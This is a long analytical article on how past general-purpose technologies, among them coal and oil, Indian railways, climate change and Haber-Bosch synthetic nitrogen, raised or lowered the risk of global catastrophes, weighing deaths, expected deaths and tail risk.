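# Past general-purpose technologies and their effect on aggregate catastrophic risk

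## What counts as catastrophic risk and how a technology changes it

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy, improves over decades, and makes many further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Industrialization, chemistry, nuclear physics, aviation and computing each created new ways for very many people to die and removed or weakened older ones. A technology's net effect on catastrophic risk is the risk it adds minus the risk it removes.

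Counting catastrophes requires a minimum size. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, an essay by an AI researcher, sets the threshold at 1 per cent of humanity killed within a decade, about 80 million people today, and lists 11 such events since 1500. An event of that size is a global catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. Aggregate catastrophic risk is the probability of a catastrophe of a given size, from any cause, over a given period. Judging whether a technology has made the world safer requires this total, because the same technology can make famine rarer and war deadlier in the same decades.

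### Which technologies count as general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into growth theory in a 1995 paper that set three conditions. As Jovanovic and Rousseau restate the first two, the technology should spread to most sectors, and it should keep improving and so keep lowering costs. The third is that it prompts complementary inventions in the industries that adopt it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) classifies artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology on these same grounds.

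Electricity illustrates the third condition. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central shaft, so the machines that used the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange the floor in the order of production. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey recount in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that this change helped make Ford's assembly line possible, and that the cheap family car it produced helped create the suburb. These later inventions depended on electricity, though none of them is part of it.

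Whether a technology counts as general-purpose is a matter of degree. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but there was no single date when it became one. Their narrow definition requires many different uses. Their wide definition also includes technologies with a single generic use, such as moving people and goods, if most of the economy relies on them, as it does on the railway and the airplane. Chemistry arguably belongs in the class too, since the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists chemical engineering beside steam engines, electricity and semiconductors.

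Scholars disagree about whether nuclear power is a general-purpose technology. Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, counts it among six, along with aircraft, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, report the more common view, which excludes both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, although the weapons transformed warfare and international relations. Ruttan's own history supports excluding nuclear power. Electric utilities treated the reactor as one more way to boil water, and by the end of the 1970s worries about safety, health and the environment had halted the growth of nuclear capacity in the United States.

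The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. He notes that a single-purpose invention like the cotton gin can have enormous consequences, and he asks whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to support general lessons. Bekar and colleagues reply that every useful category in economics has imprecise boundaries. That defence is reasonable for the study of growth, but Field's point has more force for the study of catastrophe, because how widely an economy uses a technology is a poor guide to how many people it could kill. Nuclear physics and aviation fit the definition loosely at best, but they belong alongside steam and computing here because they changed catastrophic risk so much.

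### Deaths, expected deaths and the worst case

People who disagree about whether a technology made the world safer are often measuring different things. Some count the deaths that occurred. Others estimate expected deaths per year, the average over everything that could have happened, weighted by probability. Others estimate tail risk, the probability of the very worst outcomes.

A technology can reduce deaths from ordinary hazards while raising catastrophic risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose that hazards such as disease and hunger kill a million people every year, and that an event that would kill a billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A new technology then cuts the ordinary deaths to 300,000 a year but makes the billion-death event more likely. The table gives a milder and a harsher version of this trade-off.

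| All figures invented | Before | After, milder version | After, harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths per year | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Yearly chance of the billion-death event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,100,000 | 800,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Deaths over 50 years if the event never comes | 50 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| Chance that it never comes in 50 years | 99.5% | 97.5% | 95.1% |

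In both versions, recorded deaths fall by 70 per cent over a half-century without a catastrophe, while tail risk rises fivefold in the milder version and tenfold in the harsher one. Expected deaths fall in the milder version and rise in the harsher one, but a historian with only the death records could not tell which version she was living in. Expected deaths are also an incomplete measure, because a million deaths every year and a billion deaths once in a thousand years give the same expected deaths per year. Anyone who cares whether civilization would recover therefore has reason to track tail risk separately.

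Deaths from real disasters follow the same lopsided pattern on a smaller scale. The United Nations' *2009 Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction* (UNISDR, 2009) cites an international database that recorded 8,866 disasters and about 2.28 million deaths between 1975 and 2008. Just 23 of those disasters (0.26 per cent) accounted for 78.2 per cent of the deaths. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* attributes more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009 to two storms, one in Bangladesh in 1991 and one in Myanmar in 2008. A record that missed those two storms would have counted less than a third of the deaths.

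Even the count of past deaths is less reliable than it looks. The historical list in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* shows more events in every category in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This includes famines, which better technology should have made rarer. Its author suspects that part of the increase comes from better record-keeping.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and a technology can act on each. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage, so both earthquakes and chemical plant explosions count. Exposure means the people, buildings and other assets in the hazard's way. Vulnerability means whatever makes them more susceptible to harm, such as flimsy houses, poor health, or the lack of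 a warning or an escape route.

Japan has more people exposed to tropical cyclones than the Philippines, about 22.5 million a year compared with 16 million. But UNISDR estimates that cyclones kill almost 17 times as many people a year in the Philippines, or about 24 times as many per person exposed. Japan's income per head was about six times higher, according to figures in PreventionWeb's *Mortality risk for tropical cyclones in two countries with similar exposure*.

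The exact factor of 17 is uncertain because it comes from a model and the two sources describe it differently. UNISDR applies it to the annual death toll, while PreventionWeb applies it to the toll from a cyclone of the same magnitude. If it refers to the annual toll, fiercer storms over the Philippines could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The pattern also holds well beyond this pair of countries. For equal numbers of people exposed to cyclones, UNISDR estimates that the risk of death in low-income countries is about 200 times that in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

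The three parts combine roughly by multiplication. If a hazard occurs equally often, expected deaths rise with both the number of people in its path and the share of them who die. UNISDR reports that between 1990 and 2007, exposure to floods grew by 28 per cent, vulnerability fell by 11 per cent and mortality risk rose by 13 per cent. Multiplying 1.28 by 0.89 gives 1.14, a 14 per cent increase, which is close to the reported rise. People on flood plains had become safer individually, but expected deaths still rose because many more people lived there.

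UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2011* found that mortality risk from major weather hazards was declining worldwide, even though the number of people exposed to cyclones and floods was still growing.

### How a technology changes the risk

There are seven main routes by which a technology can raise or lower catastrophic risk:

- It can create a new hazard. Nobody could have died in a nuclear explosion before 1945.
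- It can raise the maximum size of an old one. War is ancient, but nuclear weapons increase the damage that the worst war could do.
- It can spread harm more widely. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that anything with a global impact must either start at a global scale or have a means of reaching it, as a germ does by copying itself and an army by coordinating. Faster travel and communication help with both.
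- It can create a new dependence. Eliminating electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, because health care and international trade rely on it. A society that had never had electricity would run no such risk.
- It can give better warning. Disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive warning systems than in countries with limited ones, according to UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025).
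- It can provide better defence, from vaccines to sea walls. After cyclones in 1960 and 1961 killed around 20,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, the government put up 132 two-storey buildings whose upper floors served as shelters.
- It can make people richer, and wealth pays for solid houses, hospitals, forecasters and competent officials.

A single technology usually works through several of these routes, and some of them can both raise and lower risk. Wealth lowers vulnerability, but rapid growth also draws people and property towards coasts and river valleys. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013* (2013) found that world population grew by 87 per cent between 1970 and 2010, while the population of cyclone-prone coastlines grew by 192 per cent. New dependence also often comes with a benefit. A power grid runs a hospital's ventilators, for example, but the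 patients who rely on them are at risk when it fails.

### Why the net effect is hard to measure

Estimating a technology's effect on catastrophic risk means comparing the actual world with a counterfactual world without it, which nobody can observe. In that counterfactual, the technology usually still arrives, but later. Ruttan, for example, claims that the aircraft, nuclear power and computer industries would have been substantially delayed without military support. On his view, we should estimate the effect of getting them some years early, though the number of years is guesswork. *Review article*, a review of Ruttan's book-length version, judges the underlying research too casual to support its conclusions.

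*A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh* reports that the country's 1970 cyclone killed more than 300,000 people, the 2007 cyclone 3,500, and the 2020 cyclone about 20. We can't tell from these death tolls how much of the decline is due to forecasts and shelters, because the storms were different and struck different stretches of coast. We also can't observe how many people the 2020 cyclone would have killed in the Bangladesh of 1970.

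The 1991 storm killed around 139,000 people in Bangladesh, even though the country had set up its warning programme about two decades earlier. But it was a Category 5 storm and the 1970 one a Category 3, according to *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*, so the stronger cyclone killed fewer than half as many people. Protection very probably saved a great many lives, but a precise estimate would require assumptions about what each storm would have done to an unprepared coast.

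The difficulty is even greater for the worst outcomes because there is no series of events to compare, as there is with storms in Bangladesh. In the more severe version of the hypothetical example above, the technology made the danger ten times greater, yet there would be a 95% chance of seeing no evidence of the increase over the following 50 years.

The other difficulty is that technologies do not act alone. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* describes how Bangladesh's weather service bases its forecasts on radar, satellite and field data, and how warnings go out through the media, sirens, loudspeakers and mosques. Volunteers do much of the local work. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* reports that the Cyclone Preparedness Programme has 76,000 of them, who walk through their villages with megaphones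 before a storm and help frail, disabled and pregnant neighbours reach the shelters.

There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between the satellite and the volunteer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that forecasts and volunteers together save 100 lives, and that either without the other would save 10. Removing either one would then cause 90 more deaths. Crediting each with the lives that would be lost without it gives a total of 180, although only 100 were saved.

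Comparisons between countries have the same problem. UNDRR notes that most countries with warning systems also have national strategies for reducing disaster risk, and that the systems are more comprehensive where the strategies are more advanced. Some of the sixfold gap in mortality must therefore be due to the planning, and some to the wealth that often comes with it.

Institutions also shape a technology's dangers. In 1950 the US Navy decided to develop a light-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine. According to Ruttan's history, that decision led directly to the choice of a pressurized-water reactor for the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. By the mid-1960s, pressurized-water and boiling-water designs had become the industry's standards. Some of the risk attributed to nuclear power in general therefore comes from the particular reactor designs that the Navy's needs helped to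 select.

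## Coal, oil and industrialization

Industrialization began in Britain in the late eighteenth century, when coal-burning engines started to take over work that people, animals and water wheels had done. Railways and steamships followed, and in the twentieth century oil replaced coal for much transport. These changes made people far less vulnerable to a failed harvest. They also let governments fight wars that no earlier economy could have supplied, and started the build-up of carbon dioxide that is still warming the planet.

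### How energy, transport and income protect people

Before coal, nearly all of a society's energy came from recent plant growth. Wood supplied heat, and food and fodder fuelled people and draught animals, so a drought reduced both the food supply and the muscle power available to move food. Drought did not reduce the supply of coal underground, so locomotives could haul grain even when draught animals were starving.

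Transport matters because harvests rarely fail everywhere at once. Before the railways, steers moved Indian freight about 20 miles a day, compared with about 400 by train, according to an MIT article on research by the economist Dave Donaldson. A district 400 miles from the nearest surplus could therefore get grain in a day instead of nearly three weeks. Donaldson estimates that the railways raised real agricultural income by 16 per cent.

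Higher income itself protects people. A family with savings can keep eating when the price of rice doubles, and a government with a tax base can buy food for people without savings. Industrial wealth also accounts for much of the long fall in disaster deaths. Fossil fuels supply most of the energy for making synthetic fertilizer.

### Railways and famine in India

Colonial India offers a direct test of whether transport protects people, because the British built most of the railway network there during one of the worst strings of famines on record. Estimates of the deaths between 1875 and 1919 run from 15 to 30 million, as Burgess and Donaldson (2010) report in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*

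People argued over whether trade prevents famines long before anyone assembled the data. Adam Smith thought that drought in a rice-growing country would hardly ever be widespread enough to cause a famine if the government allowed free trade. Gandhi thought that railways might have made famines more frequent, because people sold their grain and it went wherever prices were highest. Economic theory doesn't settle the matter. Once a district trades with others, a local drought no longer sends food prices soaring, which helps anyone who buys food. But farmers who lose half their crop no longer get the high prices that would have made up part of the loss.

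Burgess and Donaldson studied 125 districts under direct British rule from 1875 to 1919. They scored each district each year from 0 (no mention of scarcity) to 3 (severe famine), using a history of Indian famines that draws on colonial administrators' reports. They combined these scores with rainfall records and the date each district got its first railway line, and compared how famine severity varied with rainfall in a district before and after the railway came. Their statistical model controls for permanent differences between districts and for anything that affected every district in the same year.

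Their estimates imply that before the railway, a rainfall shortfall of half a metre roughly tripled the odds of a worse famine score. Afterwards, the same shortfall raised the odds by only about 20 per cent, which could plausibly be due to chance. The result held when they allowed for the possibility that rain's influence on famine was gradually declining for other reasons. The likely mechanism is that the railways narrowed price gaps between regions, and local prices stopped responding to local harvests (Donaldson 2010, *Railroads of the Raj*).

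This is good evidence that the railways broke the link between local rain and local famine, but weaker evidence that they reduced famine overall. Burgess and Donaldson's simplest regression, which compares average famine severity with and without a railway, shows no detectable difference. Their other estimates suggest that railways reduced severity in dry conditions and increased it in wet ones. The model also controls for anything that affected all of India in the same year, so it can't show whether the network eased or worsened the effects of a countrywide drought. Burgess and Donaldson call the analysis preliminary, and their scores measure reported severity rather than deaths.

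In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), the historian Mike Davis studies the droughts that struck India, China, Brazil and other countries between 1876 and 1902, and estimates that roughly 30 to 60 million people died. He argues that merchants in India used the railways to move grain from stricken districts to central depots, where they could guard it and wait for higher prices, and that the telegraph spread price rises to towns that had no shortage of their own. India kept exporting grain to Britain during the famine of 1876–78. On Davis's account, people starved within reach of the railway because they had no money, and a government committed to free trade gave them little relief and kept collecting taxes. The Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads* gives 1902 figures for government spending of £226 million on railways and only £24 million on irrigation, which would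 have protected crops directly.

Davis and Donaldson can both be right. If local prices no longer follow the local harvest, they must depend more on demand elsewhere, which is how Davis thinks the harm came about. A railway protects people when the drought is local and they, or someone acting for them, can pay for food from outside, but it can hurt them when the drought covers a whole region or distant buyers outbid them.

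By 1919 the railways reached almost every part of India and peacetime famine had ended. The railways were not the only cause, because the government had also adopted formal rules for famine relief in the 1880s, but large-scale relief would have been very hard to deliver by bullock cart. In 1943, during the Second World War, a famine still killed perhaps three million people in Bengal, even though the region had many railways.

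### Industrial war

Railways could carry armies to frontiers as well as grain to hungry districts. Before railways, a large army took most of its food from the surrounding country and went hungry if it stayed in one place for long. Trains let a government feed and rearm its soldiers from home for years, and factories produced rifles, shells and tinned food in the quantities this required. Machines had raised output per worker, so an industrial economy could send millions of men to the front and keep producing. The countries that fought the First World War mobilized around 65 million men.

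Beyond the railhead, those armies still depended largely on horses, which is one reason the Western Front moved so little. Oil removed much of that limit. By the Second World War, armies with trucks and tanks could advance deep into a country, and bombers could attack cities hundreds of miles behind the front.

Common estimates of deaths in the First World War run from about 15 to 22 million, depending mainly on how many civilian deaths from hunger and disease historians include. These figures exclude the influenza pandemic of 1918. World population was about 1.8 billion, so the war killed between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent of humanity, a range that includes the 1 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe. The Second World War was well over the threshold, with estimates of about 50 to 85 million deaths out of 2.3 billion people, or 2.2 to 3.7 per cent. Much of the uncertainty concerns China and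 the Soviet Union, where wartime records were poor and many civilians died of hunger.

Industry was only part of the cause, since a pre-industrial war could kill on the same scale. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China between 1850 and 1864, killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people when the world held about 1.2 billion, and almost none of the fighting relied on railways or modern factories. Many victims of the Second World War also died by old methods such as starvation and shooting. But only industrial states could have fought across several continents and oceans at once, and they did most of the killing in about eight years, compared with fourteen for the Taiping Rebellion. Industrialization very probably made wars above the 1 per cent threshold more likely, although two wars are too few to estimate by how much.

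### Why air pollution is not a catastrophe

Fossil fuels also kill people in peacetime. Burning coal and oil releases fine particles that lodge deep in the lungs and raise the risk of heart disease, stroke and lung disease. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to more than eight million a year, because researchers disagree about how steeply the risk rises with exposure and how much of the pollution comes from fossil fuels.

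Air pollution kills 50 million people in a decade at five million deaths a year, and 80 million, enough to meet the threshold, at the upper estimate of eight million a year. Even at that rate, it doesn't qualify as a catastrophe because it is a chronic harm rather than an event. It shortens lives at a fairly steady rate, mostly among older people, while farms, hospitals and governments go on working.

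Air pollution still counts heavily against fossil fuels, but as ordinary deaths and not as catastrophic risk.

### Climate change as a delayed hazard

Much of the carbon dioxide from a coal fire stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so it often harms people who didn't benefit from the heat. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes, and how much damage the warming does.

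Greenhouse gas emissions are still close to their peak. In 2025 they were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016. But warming depends on the total emitted over time, so slower growth only delays it. Every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

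The second step depends on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds also change in ways that are hard to predict. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming is S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the sensitivity and C/C₀ is the concentration relative to its pre-industrial level. That ratio is now about 1.5, so carbon dioxide at today's level would eventually produce about 1.8°C of warming if S is 3°C, and about 2.9°C if S is 5°C.

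For forty years the accepted range for S was 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has narrowed its "likely" range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Ord adds that the panel considers S 95 per cent likely to be below 5°C.

Every year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects future warming from emissions and climate sensitivity. In its 2026 projection, current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100 and more afterwards, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries fully carried out their climate pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

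### How the chance of extreme warming has changed

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, expected warming was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's projection under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, although University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the drop to changes in method. In the 2026 edition, the projection under current policies is no lower, and the projection under pledges is higher, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement.

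For catastrophic risk, the upper end of the range matters more than the expected figure. Many of the most alarming forecasts used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Researchers chose it in 2007 to represent the top tenth of the scenarios then available. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this did not mean it had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, because the scenarios were not designed to be equally likely. Ord judges that the world is clearly not on that path and is heading between the two lowest of the four original pathways.

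Extreme warming therefore looks less likely than it did, both because emissions are lower than people feared and because very high climate sensitivity now seems less plausible. Ord points out that only the first change, which came from cleaner energy and climate policy, reduced the actual danger. The second is a revised estimate of how the climate responds, which has not itself changed. If the IPCC is right, industrialization was always less dangerous than people believed in 2015.

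None of this gives a firm probability of, say, 4°C of warming. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* notes that there is no consensus on how likely different levels of future emissions are. Warming could also cause further warming, because thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, and a burning or drought-stricken Amazon releases carbon.

### Could warming cause a global catastrophe?

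Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, which is only slightly above UNEP's projection for current policies. They are most concerned about famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by insects and other carriers, several of which could strike together. Warming might also help start a great-power war, or leave the world too weak to recover from one.

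Some of the most concrete support for Kemp and colleagues' argument concerns food. They cite an estimate that, in the four leading maize-producing regions, the chance of losing more than 10 per cent of production in a given year rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. They also calculate that, in a scenario with high emissions and high population growth, around two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070, compared with 30 million today.

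Other parts of the paper are less reliable. Kemp and colleagues report an 18 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, which fits badly with the IPCC range of 2.5 to 4°C that they quote beside it. If at least two-thirds of the probability lies in that range and the rest is split evenly above and below it, at most 17 per cent lies above 4°C.

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022; a different Burgess from the railway study) reply that researchers should study catastrophes, but they think the field already gives implausible futures too much attention. RCP8.5 and its successor account for about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. The scenario behind the two-billion figure assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy. Under a high but more plausible scenario, the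 IPCC expects 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and economists project losses of about 2 to 15 per cent of world output. Even on a pessimistic view of growth, income per head would still more than double in most countries. Burgess and colleagues also warn that fear of catastrophe has led to cruel policies before, such as the forced sterilizations that followed forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s.

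The income argument is a persuasive reason to doubt that humanity will go extinct or that civilization will collapse everywhere, because richer societies can pay for irrigation, air conditioning and imported food. It is a much less persuasive reason to doubt a catastrophe that kills 1 per cent of humanity. The poorest 80 million people produce a tiny share of world output, so a famine could kill that many with almost no effect on global income.

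In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accept that emissions as high as those in the worst scenarios now appear unlikely. They argue that temperatures could still reach the same levels if the climate responds more strongly than expected or if people keep emitting for longer, and note that most modelling stops at 2100. They add that catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming, because a fragile society might collapse under a moderate shock.

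To illustrate, they list five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts of climate change, the fragility of society, and the human response. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is about 5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions would be catastrophic only if the climate, harvests and relief effort also went badly. If all five layers had to fail, and did so independently, the chance would be one in ten billion. The layers affect one another, so the real probability must lie between these two figures, but the example gives no way to estimate it.

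In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, who takes extreme risks seriously, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. *Climate Endgame* mostly concerns less extreme outcomes, but the lowest threshold in its definitions is the loss of 10 per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* treats climate-driven collapse as a risk too large to ignore but gives no probability. The evidence suggests that extinction from warming is very unlikely, but it is much less informative about the chance of a famine or war in a hotter world killing 80 million people within ten years.

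### What the net verdict depends on

Whether industrialization seems to have raised or lowered catastrophic risk can depend on the period chosen. An account that ends in 1950 includes both world wars and very little of the warming. One that runs from 1950 to today includes no war on that scale and most of the fall in deaths from famine and disasters. But it also includes the Chinese famine of 1959–61, which followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize by force. An account that runs to 2200 would have to include the effects of carbon that people are emitting now.

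The verdict on industrialization depends just as much on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. If the threshold is 1 per cent of world population, the Second World War clearly qualifies and the First is a borderline case. Both must be weighed against the famines that railways and higher incomes prevented, which nobody can count. At 10 per cent, neither war qualifies, and the verdict on coal and oil depends almost entirely on what warming might still do. Someone who considers the probability of 4°C of warming negligible can reasonably conclude that industrialization reduced catastrophic risk, while the opposite conclusion is reasonable for someone who puts it at a few per cent and thinks such warming could cause several harvest failures and a major war together.

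## Synthetic nitrogen and chemical weapons

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen, which usually comes from natural gas or coal. Ammonia is the starting point for nearly all nitrogen fertilizer and most military explosives. The inventor of the process, the German chemist Fritz Haber, also directed the first large gas attack of the First World War.

### How ammonia removed a limit on harvests

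Plants need more nitrogen than any other nutrient, and it was scarce on pre-industrial farms, according to TABLE, a group that studies food systems. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but plants can't use it until it is "fixed", or bound to another element such as hydrogen. In nature, bacteria do most of the fixing, and many of them live on the roots of beans and clover.

Every harvest removes fixed nitrogen from the field. Farmers replaced it by spreading manure, which mostly recycled nitrogen the land already had, or by planting clover and beans, which often took the place of grain. They could also buy guano from Peru or saltpetre from Chile, but those deposits were finite.

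Haber filed his patent in 1908, and Carl Bosch scaled up the laboratory method for industrial use. The first plant, at Oppau in Germany, fixed about 7,300 tons of nitrogen in its first year, 1913. A century later the world was producing more than 120 million tons a year, according to Slate (2013).

The First World War began a year after Oppau opened, and the Allied blockade cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre. Ammonia from Haber's process replaced the saltpetre in German explosives. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) argues that this prevented what might have been a swift Allied victory. Germany also had another, less efficient way to fix nitrogen, so nobody can say how much sooner it would have run out of shells without Haber's process. The army's demand for nitrogen left less for German farms, which added to the hunger caused by the blockade.

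Erisman et al. also link Haber-Bosch nitrogen to 100 to 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars. That is close to common totals for all the century's war deaths, so it reflects how widely armies used this nitrogen rather than how many people would have lived without it. Countries with access to Chile could have made explosives from its saltpetre, and many of the victims were not killed by explosives.

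### How many people it feeds

Erisman et al. estimated that Haber-Bosch nitrogen fed 44 per cent of humanity in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. They compared the actual population with the number of people that farms could have supported without the process. They assumed that, in that case, other improvements such as better seeds and machinery would have raised farm productivity by only 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000.

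The scholar Vaclav Smil reached a similar figure by tracing the nitrogen in food to its sources. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* explains that cropland supplies about 85 per cent of the nitrogen in the protein people eat, and that about half of that comes from synthetic fertilizer. Multiplying these shares gives about 43 per cent, which Smil rounds down to 40. The result is sensitive to the shares used. A summary of Smil's book on the blog xefer (2004) puts them at 75 and 40 per cent, which gives 30 per cent.

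Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) covers the years to 2023, but its figures after 2008 add no new evidence about the share of people fed by synthetic nitrogen, because it applies the 2008 share of 48 per cent to each later year's population. It also cites a later estimate by Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli, who calculate that synthetic nitrogen fed 3.8 billion people in 2019, roughly half of humanity.

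These estimates all depend on what people eat and how they farm. In 2005, farms used about 100 million tonnes of Haber-Bosch nitrogen, while people consumed only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, dairy and meat. Much of the rest washed into rivers or escaped into the air, and animals turn only a small part of the nitrogen in their feed into food. With less fertilizer, farms could therefore waste less nitrogen and people could eat less meat. In *Nitrogen and Food Production*, Smil (2002) argues that better farming, more efficient feeding of animals and gradual changes in diet could supply a growing population without massive increases in nitrogen use.

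The most productive traditional farms also show there was no fixed limit. They fed about five people per hectare, according to xefer, while Erisman et al. put the world average in 2008 at 4.3. But those farms needed good soil, a lot of labour and a diet with little meat, so the whole world could not have matched them.

Most of the nearly four billion people the process feeds would never have been born without it, so it did not save them from starving. But now that they are alive and depend on the fertilizer, losing it could cause mass starvation.

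### Whether it lowered the risk or moved it

Synthetic nitrogen made food more plentiful, and a surplus makes a bad harvest easier to survive because grain meant for animals or biofuel can feed people instead. But farmers now need new nitrogen every year. An investor interviewed in CNBC's *It's not just oil and gas* (2026) points out that farmers can skip a season of potash or phosphate, the other main fertilizers, but not of nitrogen. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that 1.07 billion people rely on food grown with imported nitrogen fertilizer, according to Food Ingredients First's *Strait of Hormuz crisis exposes fertilizer supply risks and food security pressures*.

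Two recent shocks have tested this dependence. Fertilizer prices more than doubled in 2021 and rose another 55 per cent in 2022, when supplies from Russia and Belarus were disrupted. Urea, the most widely traded nitrogen fertilizer, reached about $925 a tonne, according to Noria Research.

The other shock began on 28 February 2026, when war between Iran and the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* (Arita, Wang and Glauber, 2026) calculates that the closure blocked exports from plants able to ship about 21 million tonnes of urea a year. The price of urea rose from around $400 a tonne to more than $850 in April, then fell to $453 in June, according to World Trade Organization figures in ABNA's *La crise mondiale des engrais s’aggrave* (2026). World exports of nitrogen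 fertilizer in the first half of the year were about 9 per cent lower than a year earlier. Saudi exports fell by 63 per cent, but China, the United States and others made up part of the loss.

Farmers in the Northern Hemisphere had already secured much of their fertilizer, and natural gas prices rose less than in 2022 (World Bank, *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*). By October the World Bank's fertilizer price index had lost all of its spring increase (World Bank, *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts*, 2026). Phosphate remained expensive because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz also cut off much of the sulfur used to make it (IFPRI, *How are fertilizer markets coping*, 2026).

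The FAO forecast the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026), even though the FAO's figure, taken literally, implies that a 9 per cent fall in nitrogen exports would remove the food of about 96 million people. This is partly because many farmers had bought their fertilizer before the war. Crops also respond much less to the last sack of fertilizer than to the first, so a small cut reduces the harvest by less than the average effect of fertilizer would suggest. The chief executive of the fertilizer company Yara warned that the world could lose up to ten billion meals a week, about 6 per cent of all meals if everyone eats three a day. The 2026 harvest gives no sign of a loss that large.

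The 2027 harvest could be worse. In November 2026 the UN official leading a plan to get fertilizer ships through the Strait of Hormuz said that 45 million people could face acute food insecurity if farmers keep missing planting seasons (Villalobos and Pollard, in *UN official urges Iran, US to let fertilisers through Hormuz Strait*). The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) describes a possible food crisis if expensive energy, attacks on grain ships in the Black Sea and a very strong El Niño coincide, with food prices in 2027 12 per cent higher than the bank otherwise expects. Many poor families would go hungry, but this would be far less severe than a famine that kills 80 million people.

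Neither shock shows what would happen if most of the world's ammonia plants stopped for several years, as they might after a very large war or a long failure of power and gas supplies. Stocks would run down, yields would fall everywhere at once, and no region would have a surplus to export. *Cost-competitive decentralized ammonia fertilizer production can increase food security* (Tonelli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) studies one possible protection, making ammonia in small electric plants on farms.

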